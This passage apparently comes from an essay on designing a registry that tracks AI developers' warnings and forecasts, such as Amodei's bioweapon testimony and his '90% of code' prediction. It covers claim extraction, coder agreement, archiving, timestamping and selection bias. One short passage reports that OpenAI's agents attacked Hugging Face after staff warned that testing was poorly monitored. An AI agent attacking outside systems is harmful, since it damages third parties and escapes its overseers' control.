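Amodei didn't say who should judge whether AI can fill in *all* the missing pieces, and any judge would need a list of those pieces. Anthropic had one, but Amodei told the senators that he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered them private briefings. There were good reasons not to publish a guide to the hard parts of making a biological weapon, but without the list, outsiders can't apply the test he set.

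Compilers have to choose a substitute judge and mark the choice as their own. They could use a government institute that tests models with the safeguards switched off, or a panel of biosecurity experts who have seen the study. Either would be better than the developer, which would be judging its own chief executive's statement.

Amodei later offered a more public test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the transcript of a March 10, 2025 interview, he described a level of danger at which an unskilled person, just by talking to a model, could do things that take a doctorate in virology. He said that Anthropic's models might reach that level the same year. This claim needs its own entry because it has a new deadline and a different test from the 2023 warning. Meeting the new test would not necessarily settle the earlier warning,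 since an unskilled person might match a virologist and still lack some of the pieces on Anthropic's list.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

The same interview contains the best-documented case of a forecast that people could not agree how to check. Amodei was forecasting a capability and attached no danger to it, so the forecast is included here only to show how loose wording makes a claim hard to check.

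When the interviewer asked how AI would affect jobs, Amodei answered that Anthropic was finding that "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He did not say how anyone should measure this, or whether he meant code written at Anthropic, as "what we are finding" suggests, or everyone's code, as "the world" suggests.

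Journalists chose the wider reading. Fore's (2025) Fortune article, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, appeared three days later and gave the figure as 90% of "all the code produced". A photo caption changed the "may" in the twelve-month forecast to "will". Fore also quoted IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who thought 20–30% more realistic. Google was already reporting more than 25% for its own new code. Krishna and Amodei may have disagreed about the future or been talking about different code.

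The six months ended on September 10, 2025. That month, Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In another interview, with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was the case on many teams, though not uniformly.

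Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim a little over seven months after the forecast, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He read it as being about Anthropic alone, the interpretation most favorable to Amodei. He defined the relevant code as the kind that Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they add to the company's shared code bases. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, and probably single-use scripts. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort a person might have written.

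He concluded that the forecast had failed by that measure. He believed AI wrote about 90% of the added lines on a minority of teams, but closer to 50% across the company. If he counted all useful code, including throwaway scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though hard to measure. Some of his evidence came from private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't repeat the check. He urged the company to publish a figure with its method, for instance in a system card.

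In early 2026, in Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. But he now called it "a very weak criterion" and said people had misunderstood him as predicting that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described a series of milestones leading from one to the other: AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and demand for engineers falls by 90% only after that.

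This account and Greenblatt's verdict conflict less than they seem to. Greenblatt had guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true after nine to fifteen months, between December 2025 and June 2026. Amodei told Patel that it had come true but didn't say when, so it may have come true late. He also placed the forecast "eight or nine months ago", when it was about eleven months old. Relying on his memory would move the deadline from September to the last weeks of 2025.

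On March 13, 2026, a year after the forecast, the technology blog Daring Fireball revisited it in *Claim Chowder* (2026). The blog had marked the date expecting the forecast to look laughable, but *Claim Chowder* conceded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. The post gave no measurements. It objected that much of this code belonged to apps and services that nobody would have written before. If programmers write as many lines as they did a year ago and AI adds ten times as many, AI's share is 91%, even though it hasn't replaced any human-written lines.

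| Whose code, measured how | Who judged it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added to Anthropic's shared code, company-wide | Greenblatt, seven months on | False, about 50% |
| The same, on some Anthropic teams | Greenblatt, seven months on | True for a minority |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Greenblatt, seven months on | Possibly true |
| Lines at Anthropic and many of its customers | Amodei, early 2026 | True, with no date given |
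| All new lines everywhere | Daring Fireball, one year on | Probably true by then |

Before the deadline for a forecast like this, compilers can list the plausible readings next to Amodei's words and give each one its own test. Writing a precise version and attributing it to him would not repair the forecast. They can also write to the developer to ask which reading he meant, and publish the reply or note that none came. If the readings later give different results, compilers should record that the answer depends on the reading. If the registry allows only one verdict per entry, they should record that they cannot judge the claim.

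### Words such as "could" and "likely"

Amodei gave no probability for either forecast. Elsewhere in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. A careless compiler might attach that figure to the code forecast, which came a few minutes later. Greenblatt's own estimate for the code forecast, about 65%, is a sensible guess. He assumed that someone who says "three to six months" thinks the middle of that range is as likely to be too late as too early.

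People have long known that such guesses vary. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

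Official scales haven't removed the problem, partly because they differ. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. In American intelligence reports it means 55–80%. *Effective Communication of Uncertainty in the IPCC Reports* (David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and Stephen Broomell, 2012) found that people took the panel's terms to mean less extreme probabilities than it intended. For example, they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel did. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Printing the numbers next to the words made readers more consistent.

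Their finding about prior views should worry anyone compiling danger claims. A compiler who thinks developers exaggerate may read "likely" as 85% and treat a miss as a serious error, while one who trusts developers may read it as 60% and dismiss the same miss. This is another reason to leave the probability blank, as with Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. Researchers who need numbers can apply one published scale to every speaker, provided they choose it before they see the results.

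Groups of entries are more informative than any single one. If speakers called twenty forecasts "likely", between 11 and 16 should come true on the intelligence scale, and at least 13 on the climate panel's. If only four did, the speakers were overconfident on either scale, as long as the forecasts didn't all depend on the same event.

"Could" needs different treatment because it has two meanings. "This model could help a novice make a weapon" describes an ability that somebody can test, while "this could happen by 2027" means only that the speaker doesn't rule the event out. Compilers should mark which sense applies and treat the second like any other statement that a developer cannot rule a danger out, so it would not count as a failed prediction if 2027 passed without the event. Because a developer could hedge every warning this way and never be wrong, the registry should also publish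 how many of each developer's warnings are hedged, so that readers can see who has avoided errors by predicting very little.

### One claim or several?

Before compilers can count claims, they have to decide where one ends and the next begins. A workable test is whether one part of a statement could turn out true and another false. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months and nearly all of it within twelve counts as two claims, because the parts have different deadlines and he was surer of the first.

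His testimony can be split further into separate claims. The first, that AI tools could already supply some of the missing knowledge, was about 2023, so a judge could have settled it at once. The second is his warning about the next two to three years. The written version adds his suspicion that similar misuse "may be possible in the cyber, chemical, and nuclear domains". This counts as three more claims, because he could be right about hacking and wrong about nuclear weapons. The written version also mentions, without giving a date, that a sufficiently powerful AI might one day threaten humanity as a whole.

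The three wordings of the biological warning, by contrast, should stay in one entry. The sample inclusion rule requires a new entry when the deadline, probability or harm changes, so applying it mechanically would split the warning Amodei gave in one afternoon at the Senate into three entries. He was clearly repeating himself, since he referred back to his own testimony as he spoke. The rule needs an exception that treats rewordings on a single occasion as variants of one entry, with the prepared version as the main text.

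Splitting a statement can also distort it. Microsoft's *Claimify*, which describes an automatic system for extracting factual claims from text, gives the example of a sentence calling cars and trucks the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. Because the sentence is about the two together, neither a claim about cars alone nor one about trucks alone follows from it.

How compilers split statements into claims affects the totals, even when they split carefully. If they divide each warning into five claims but leave each reassurance whole, a warning will count five times as much as a reassurance in any percentage of claims. Each entry should therefore include an ID number for its source statement, so that researchers can count by statement as well as by claim and see whether the result changes.

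### Letting a model find the claims

Reading every system card, filing and interview by hand is slow, so language models could help. Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting group Sage, tested them on an article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* compares the models' results with those of human readers, who had found 14 technology predictions in the article for an earlier study by Arb Research.

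OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with the settings that should make a model's output most repeatable. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was steadier and found between 12 and 17. In the run that Spicer considered representative, the model listed 15 predictions, which matched 10 of the human readers' 14. Some of the 15 counted as duplicates because several specific predictions matched one vaguer prediction from the human readers.

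Two of the four predictions the model missed concerned birth rates and policies to reduce them, and Spicer suspected that the model had excluded them as unrelated to technology. The other two concerned a space station and a return to the moon, which the model had probably merged into other predictions about space. If so, the model had detected all four but applied a different rule about what to include in the first two cases and about how to split predictions in the other two. Clearer instructions might have recovered them.

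Spicer also had the model score each prediction as right, ambiguous or wrong. It gave 7 of the 10 matched predictions the same score as the human readers, so it agreed with them on both the prediction and the score for only half of the original 14. Even this may overstate how well the method works, because he had adjusted his instructions several times to bring the scores closer to the human ones and tested them on the same one article. The models also already had information about how Asimov's predictions had turned out.

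Both models date from 2024, and their successors are far more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to what a compiler could achieve now. The method is still worth repeating, especially running the same document several times. If a model finds different claims on each run, compilers can pool the results and have a person check every candidate against the source. Implicit claims will be harder to extract. Asimov's article was made up of predictions, and Spicer wondered whether the approach would work on texts that make predictions less openly. A warning in a system card may be half a sentence in a paragraph about test results.

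More recent work has focused on the quality of the claims a model extracts. In a paper accepted by a leading computational linguistics conference in 2025, Microsoft researchers first gave GPT-4o a simple instruction to break a text about emerging markets into separate claims. It produced 30, including several unverifiable opinions. It also restated a United Nations finding as plain fact, and a registry entry made that way would not show who made the claim.

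Claimify divides the text into sentences and keeps the surrounding context with each one. It then discards unverifiable content, resolves ambiguities if the context allows, and writes claims that make sense on their own. According to Microsoft, 99% of the resulting claims follow from their source sentence. That figure shows that Claimify seldom invents claims, but it doesn't count the claims Claimify misses, so compilers would need to measure omissions separately.

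Microsoft's researchers paid particular attention to conditions dropped from claims. One of their examples is a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries broke their obligations. Without the condition about broken obligations, a fact-checker would probably call the sentence false. The guardrails clause missing from Amodei's spoken testimony could affect a verdict in the same way.

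A registry should keep ambiguous sentences and list their possible readings. Claimify instead labels a sentence and extracts nothing when it can't determine which of two meanings the sentence has. This makes sense for checking facts, where a wrong guess does harm. But developers' most disputed statements are often ambiguous, and a registry that dropped them would have no entry for a forecast like Amodei's on code.

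### Do two people reach the same decision?

Whether people or models do the reading, compilers need to know how far the entries depend on who did it. The usual check is to have two coders apply the inclusion rule to the same passages without conferring. Suppose they judge 100 passages, with these results:

| | Coder B includes | Coder B excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A includes** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
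| **Coder A excludes** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 30 inclusions and 50 exclusions out of 100 passages, so their agreement is 0.80. Each coder includes 40% of the passages. If both chose at random at that rate, they would both include a passage 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of the time and both exclude it 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of the time, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.52.

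Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement, though they admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary.

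The registry has 30 entries if it admits only passages that both coders include, and 50 if it admits any passage that either coder includes. That difference could easily change the share of warnings that came true, so with a kappa of 0.58, the compilers should either tighten the inclusion rule or publish results for both versions.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when claims are rare, as they are in most long documents. Suppose the coders again agree on 80 of 100 passages, but this time they both include 5 and both exclude 75, and each coder alone includes 10 of the remaining 20. Each now includes only 15 passages, so chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.22. Most of their agreement is on passages to exclude, and they disagree on 20 of the 25 passages that at least one of them included.

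Compilers should calculate kappa separately for the most troublesome decisions, such as whether a claim is about a capability or an actual harm, and whether it is conditional. They must do this before the coders discuss their differences, because two colleagues can come to agree on almost everything through discussion, and kappa will then no longer show whether someone else using the same written rule would have built the same registry.

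## How are claims archived and dated before the outcome is known?

Readers cannot check an entry if the page it was based on has since changed or disappeared, even if two coders agreed perfectly on the entry. The archive has to prove that the developer published the words, when it published them, and that the compilers wrote their entry before anyone knew the outcome.

A saved copy of Amodei's September 2026 essay warning about swarms of AI agents would prove that he published the warning, and a copy captured on September 12 would show that he had published it by then. But someone could find that copy in 2028, when everyone knew whether such a swarm had appeared, and write a registry entry with a test chosen to make him look right or wrong. Only a dated record of the entry itself, including its test, rules this out.

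| Evidence | Did the developer publish these words? | When? | Did the entry precede the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compilers' own saved copy | Only on the compilers' word | Only on the compilers' word | No evidence |
| Copies in two independent archives | Strong evidence | No later than the capture | No evidence |
| Public timestamp on the saved copy | Only on the compilers' word | The file existed by that date | No evidence |
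| Public timestamp on the entry | No evidence | No evidence | Strong evidence |

### How fast sources disappear

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) has the best-known measurements of how many web pages disappear. In October 2023, Pew's researchers tried to open just under a million pages that Common Crawl, a service that regularly copies much of the web, had collected between 2013 and 2023. A quarter of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013, about a fifth of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023. In most cases the website still worked and only the page was missing.

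Social media posts disappear faster. Pew also collected nearly 5 million public posts on Twitter, now X, in the spring of 2023 and checked them every day until mid-June. By then, 18% were no longer visible. About 1% had gone within an hour of posting, 3% within a day and 10% within a week. A compiler who gathered posts weekly could therefore miss up to 10% of them, while one who gathered them daily could miss up to 3%. Posts by AI researchers may last longer, since the posts that vanished tended to come from newer accounts with few followers. But in 60% of cases the whole account was no longer visible, so if one researcher leaves X, a registry could lose the source for many entries.

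Pew counted a page as lost only if it returned one of nine error codes, so a page that loaded with different text counted as still available. For a registry, changed text can be a more serious loss than a missing page, because readers get no warning that the text has changed.

AI companies have made such edits. In January 2024, Sam Biddle of the Intercept reported that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. OpenAI had said the rewrite was meant to make the page clearer, and it kept a ban on using its service to develop weapons. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had taken down several voluntary safety commitments it made with the Biden administration in 2023. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had spotted the deletion, and Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments. Neither passage was a danger claim, but a company could remove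 a warning or a reassurance in the same way, and nobody could prove it without a copy of the earlier version. Companies do announce some changes, as OpenAI did in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) when it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks.

### Trouble at the two usual archives

The obvious place to save a page is the Wayback Machine, which the nonprofit Internet Archive has run since 1996, but in 2026 many news publishers were blocking it. Lozo (2026) reported in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive* that major outlets wanted to keep AI companies from training models on their archived articles. By May, the journalism site Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 American local news sites limiting the archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Many of these sites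 belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners.

The publishers seem to have blocked the Wayback Machine because they feared AI companies would use it to take their work. Andrew Deck, one of the Nieman Lab reporters, said that none of the publishers could name a company that had done so. Compilers can no longer assume that the Wayback Machine holds a newspaper's interview with an AI executive. The blocks don't affect the developers' own websites, so system cards and company blog posts should be easier to save.

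Pages can also disappear from the Wayback Machine after being captured. Archiveteam's volunteer-maintained *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* explains that the Wayback Machine shows a message when a site is fully excluded. When an exclusion covers only a certain period, the captures from that period are hidden without any message. A gap in the Wayback Machine is therefore poor evidence that a page didn't exist at the time.

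Many people used archive.today, an unrelated service, for a second copy. In January 2026 it began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that on February 18, Wikipedia editors saw evidence that the operator had altered archived pages, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later, English Wikipedia decided to remove its almost 700,000 links to the service. According to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, the evidence suggested that the operator wanted to discredit the blogger.

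One editor fairly objected that the known alterations all came from this single quarrel, so they are weak evidence of how common tampering is in the rest of the collection. But the service still can't be used as proof, because a developer who disputed an entry could now reasonably reply that the operator has changed pages before. Compilers can still use archive.today to find lost text, provided they label it unconfirmed until another copy turns up.

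The Wikipedia editors suggested Ghost Archive and Megalodon as replacements. Perma.cc, which Harvard's law library built for courts and scholars, is another option. Whichever service compilers choose, each of the two archives must have fetched the page itself. The Internet Archive has taken in recent Common Crawl data, for instance, so a page in both collections may come from a single capture.

### Capturing a page, a PDF, a video and a post

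For an ordinary web page, such as an executive's essay, the procedure has five steps:

1. Submit the address to the Wayback Machine's "Save Page Now" service and to a second archive.
2. Open both copies and find the passage. Scripts, paywalls and login screens often defeat archives, which then hold a blank page.
3. Save the page locally, both as a web archive file, which keeps what the site's server sent, and as an image of what a reader saw.
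4. Record the address, the time in a stated time zone, and the name of the person who captured it.
5. Calculate a *hash* of each local file (a short fingerprint of its contents) and have a public service timestamp it.

A PDF is easier to verify than a web page. Two people who separately download the same PDF will usually get identical hashes, but this seldom works with web pages because sites often send slightly different code to each visitor. Compilers should therefore download the original PDF instead of printing the web page to a new one. They should download it again at every later check, because a company can replace the file without changing its address.

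Compilers should also keep the PDF when they extract its text. The AGORA collection of AI policies records the source and retrieval date of each text and PDF. It holds a plain-text copy of the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, OpenAI (2023), with a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing. In several places, including the company's name, the copy has a lowercase L instead of the capital I in "AI". Readers would hardly notice, but a search for "AI" would miss those sentences.

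Web archives often save the page around a video without the video itself, so compilers should keep a local copy where copyright law allows. They should also note the video's full length and make a transcript with a time mark at least every minute. The entry should give the start and end times of the claim and the question that prompted it. Someone then has to check the transcript by listening to the passage, since transcripts can contain errors, as the unofficial one of Amodei's Senate testimony did. If the publisher later trims the video, the time marks will shift, and compilers can identify the cause by comparing the new length with the one they recorded.

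A screenshot of a social media post is weak evidence by itself because it is easy to fake. Compilers should save the post's address, which on X also encodes when it was posted, along with the whole thread and any post it replies to. They should submit the address to both archives the same day. If neither archive can get past the login screen, a second person should capture the post separately and sign the record.

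### What a hash and a timestamp prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one for this purpose, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Nobody knows a practical way to alter a saved essay and keep its SHA-256 hash. It would take about 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number. A dishonest compiler could more easily prepare two versions with the same hash in advance, to swap them later, but this would still take about 2^128 attempts, a 39-digit number. Compilers should avoid the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, because researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash for both. Recording a second hash from an unrelated function,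 such as SHA-3, protects the archive if someone finds a weakness in SHA-256.

A hash doesn't include a date, so compilers send it to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service receives only the hash, so compilers can timestamp even a video they have no right to publish.

Readers then have to trust the service not to backdate anything. Compilers can avoid this by publishing the hash somewhere that many people keep copies of. In the 1990s a company called Surety began printing hashes in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where nobody could change them without altering every library's copy. OpenTimestamps, a free service, does the same with Bitcoin's public ledger and can date a hash to within a few hours.

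A timestamping service can date many files by publishing a single hash. It hashes the files' hashes together in pairs, then repeats this with the results until only one hash remains. With 1,024 files this takes ten rounds, and anyone who holds one of the files needs only ten other hashes to show that it is covered by the published one.

If a reader recalculates the hash of a saved file and it matches the timestamped one, the file existed by that date and nobody has changed it since. The independent archives still matter because a forged page can be hashed and timestamped as easily as a real one, so a match doesn't show that the developer wrote the words. The timestamp also doesn't show when the developer first published them. If compilers timestamped Amodei's essay in October 2026, that would prove only that the copy existed by then.

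Compilers could also cheat with genuine timestamps. They could write one entry with a strict test and another with a lenient one, timestamp both in private, and publish whichever gave the result they wanted. Publishing each entry in full when it is written prevents this.

### Keeping the log honest

Compilers should capture sources at fixed intervals stated in the registry's rules. They might save listed accounts and safety pages every day, and check every month whether published reports have been replaced. If a safety page reads differently on March 1 and March 2, the company edited it between those captures. Saving pages only when a company is in the news would mostly catch edits by those companies. Compilers should also log failed captures, so that readers can tell a technical fault from a day when nobody tried.

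The entries belong in an *append-only log*, where compilers can add records but not remove them. Each new record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone changes record 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 41, and repairing record 41 breaks the match with record 42. Because the compilers hold the whole log, they could still rewrite every record from 40 onwards. They can guard against this by publicly timestamping the newest hash every week, since a rewritten log would no longer match the timestamped hashes.

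Compilers should correct mistakes in a new record, where they explain what changed, when and why, and leave the first version visible. Adding the official transcript of Amodei's testimony to an entry based on the unofficial one is harmless. But if compilers change a deadline or a test after evidence about the outcome has started to appear, they should publish the result under both versions. If a court or copyright owner forces them to withdraw a text, they can leave its number, its hash and the reason for the withdrawal in place.

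### Does registering in advance change results?

The best evidence that it does comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. It includes only those with direct costs above $500,000 a year, because researchers nearly always publish trials of that size whatever they find. From 2000 onwards, all the teams registered their trials publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results. Registration required them to name a *primary outcome*, the main measure by which they would judge the treatment.

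| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 2,000 times. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If they had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, they might have reported success in nearly half the trials, not far from the earlier rate.

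Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials that used placebos hardly changed, from 60% to 64%, so a shift to testing treatments against effective drugs is an unlikely explanation. Industry had a part in 92% of the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. Two other explanations were harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. Every later trial was registered in advance and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin declined to call the link causal.

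Null results are also common in big trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials, of which only 33 significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. By comparison, the early heart trials seem to have succeeded unusually often and the later ones unusually rarely.

According to the start dates in Kaplan and Irvin, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Those teams must have registered partway through, so registration could limit what they reported but not how they had designed the study. This makes the trials more like a registry of danger claims, whose compilers also record a prediction after it is made but before the result is known.

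The contrast is larger in psychology. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan for a study before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. More than 300 journals offered this format by late 2021, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. That year Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers and found that the first hypothesis failed in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the standard papers. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites this result and an earlier count by Christopher Allen and David Mehler, who found null results in about 60% of registered reports, five times the usual rate.

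But researchers chose the format themselves, and they may prefer it for ideas they doubt. More than half of the 71 registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it. Such doubt can't explain most of the gap, because even in the new studies the first hypothesis held up only half the time. The effect of the journals' promise to publish is harder to separate from the effect of registration. The promise brings failed studies into print that would otherwise have gone unpublished, which would raise the failure rate even if registration didn't change how researchers handled their data.

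The *European Journal of Parapsychology* began trying a form of registered report in the mid-1970s. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared the journal's registered and unregistered studies over 17 years. They found only "circumstantial evidence" that the practice had reduced questionable research methods.

Registering a plan without a journal's review seems to have less effect. Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz reported in 2019 that 64% of psychology papers with some form of advance registration had positive results, compared with 79% of the rest. One reason may be that researchers don't always follow their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* checked 459 registered plans against the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, more than half added one, and about a fifth reversed the direction of a prediction.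 A registry of danger claims is likely to depart from its plans in similar ways unless an outsider compares its published results with its log.

The comparison with medicine is only partial, because a registry of danger claims binds only its compilers. Registering a trial binds the people who make the prediction, who also name the outcome, run the study and report the result. Amodei never agreed to the compilers' test for his warning, and he can still say later that he meant something else, as he did with his forecast about code.

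The registry can limit its compilers' considerable freedom to choose which reading of a vague sentence to test, who judges it and whether a condition applied. Such choices can matter a lot. Nearly half the heart trials, 12 in all, found a benefit on a secondary measure, so their results could have changed if that had been the main measure. Fixing the choices early would probably help a registry too, but the trials don't show by how much. Developers might also respond to a registry by speaking more carefully or avoiding dates altogether.

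### Starting late

A registry that begins in December 2026 has missed years of warnings, but most of the sources probably survive. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* rechecked Pew's full collection of 5.4 million web addresses, which includes links from news, government and Wikipedia pages. About 26% of the addresses were dead, including 16% that had copies in the Wayback Machine and about 10% that did not. Another 18% still worked but had no copy there, so they could be lost at any time.

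Those totals somewhat overstate the archive's coverage, because much of Pew's sample came from Common Crawl data that the Internet Archive had also taken in. The Wayback Machine had copies of only about 38% of the dead general pages from 2013, or 15% of all general pages from that year. The article's opening summary wrongly says that the archive rescued 15% of the *dead* pages, and the Internet Archive's help page repeats the mistake. Pew couldn't share its Twitter data, so the analysis doesn't show how many deleted posts survive.

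Anyone starting a registry late should therefore save staff posts and interviews first, then company web pages. Securities filings and Senate transcripts can wait, since the government keeps copies. If a page has changed, older captures in the Wayback Machine may still show the original wording and a date by which it was public. Dan Luu, a programmer who checked futurists' old predictions, used an archived page this way.

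A retrospective entry, such as one for Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons, remains retrospective even if a perfect archived copy of the claim exists from the time. OpenAI's goal of automated AI research by March 2028 is still open, so compilers can record it as prospective even though Jakub Pachocki stated it in 2025. They should give both the date of the statement and the date they wrote the test, because anyone who writes the test in December 2026 has already seen more than a year of progress towards the goal.

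## How does selection distort the record, and what corrects it?

A secure log can contain a badly skewed selection of claims. Its compilers could archive and timestamp forty famous false alarms flawlessly and still mislead readers about how often developers' warnings fail. Bias can enter when people notice, remember or search for claims, and again when they decide which results to count.

### Memorable misses and memorable hits

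Suppose 100 claims are now due and 30 of them came true. Compilers working from memory recall 20% of the hits and 60% of the misses, perhaps because false alarms make better stories. Their list has 6 hits and 42 misses, an apparent hit rate of 12.5%. If they instead recall 60% of the hits and 20% of the misses, their list has 18 hits and 14 misses, and the apparent rate is 56%. The true rate is 30% in both cases, and every entry on both lists could be accurate.

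In general, if *p* is the true hit rate, *h* the share of hits that compilers recall and *m* the share of misses they recall:

apparent hit rate = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × m)

For any given true rate, only the ratio of *h* to *m* affects the estimate. Compilers who recall 2% of the hits and 6% of the misses also get 12.5%, from a tenth as many claims. Gathering more claims in the same way therefore lengthens the list but leaves the estimate just as wrong. Compilers can correct this by searching the whole source pool, or a random sample of it, instead of relying on memory.

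The best-known supposed miss is OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and withheld the full model. It released a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. OpenAI listed four kinds of misuse it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. It gave no deadline or probability, and said of its decision to withhold the model, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

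In August OpenAI reported research from Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles, which a person had helped to select, credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. In November OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The first nine months therefore supported the claim about what the model could do, but produced little evidence that anyone had misused it.

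People now remember a simpler version of events. *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, written seven years later for the technology site The Decoder, says that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" and that the feared harms "never materialized". The first phrase doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement, and the second claims much more than the company's own nine-month check could show.

The sample inclusion rule would exclude this famous miss because it predates January 2023 and the misuse OpenAI listed falls short of the rule's threshold for serious harm. Compilers could widen the rule to admit it, but they would then have to search for every comparable statement from 2019, including correct ones that nobody remembers. Adding only GPT-2, because everyone has heard of it, would be the mistake that the formula describes.

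People can also remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't. On September 29, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) treated the emails as a warning that a greedy company had ignored.

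He may be right about that. But reporters had reason to look for those emails only because the attack happened, and hardly anyone looks for emails about tests in which nothing went wrong, so the story can't show how often such alarms prove justified. The emails also wouldn't qualify for the registry, because the employees wrote them in private.

### Counting before the deadline

Some distortions would remain even if compilers found every claim. For example, a registry might hold 20 warnings, each with a three-year window, of which nine would come true, three in each year.

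| End of year | Came true so far | Failed | Still open | Hits among settled warnings | Hits among all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 100% | 15% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 45% | 45% |

A warning that something will happen can come true on any day before its deadline, but it can fail only when the deadline passes. Every entry settled in the first two years is therefore a hit, so the hit rate among settled entries is too high. Counting open warnings as failures makes the rate too low, at 15% after a year.

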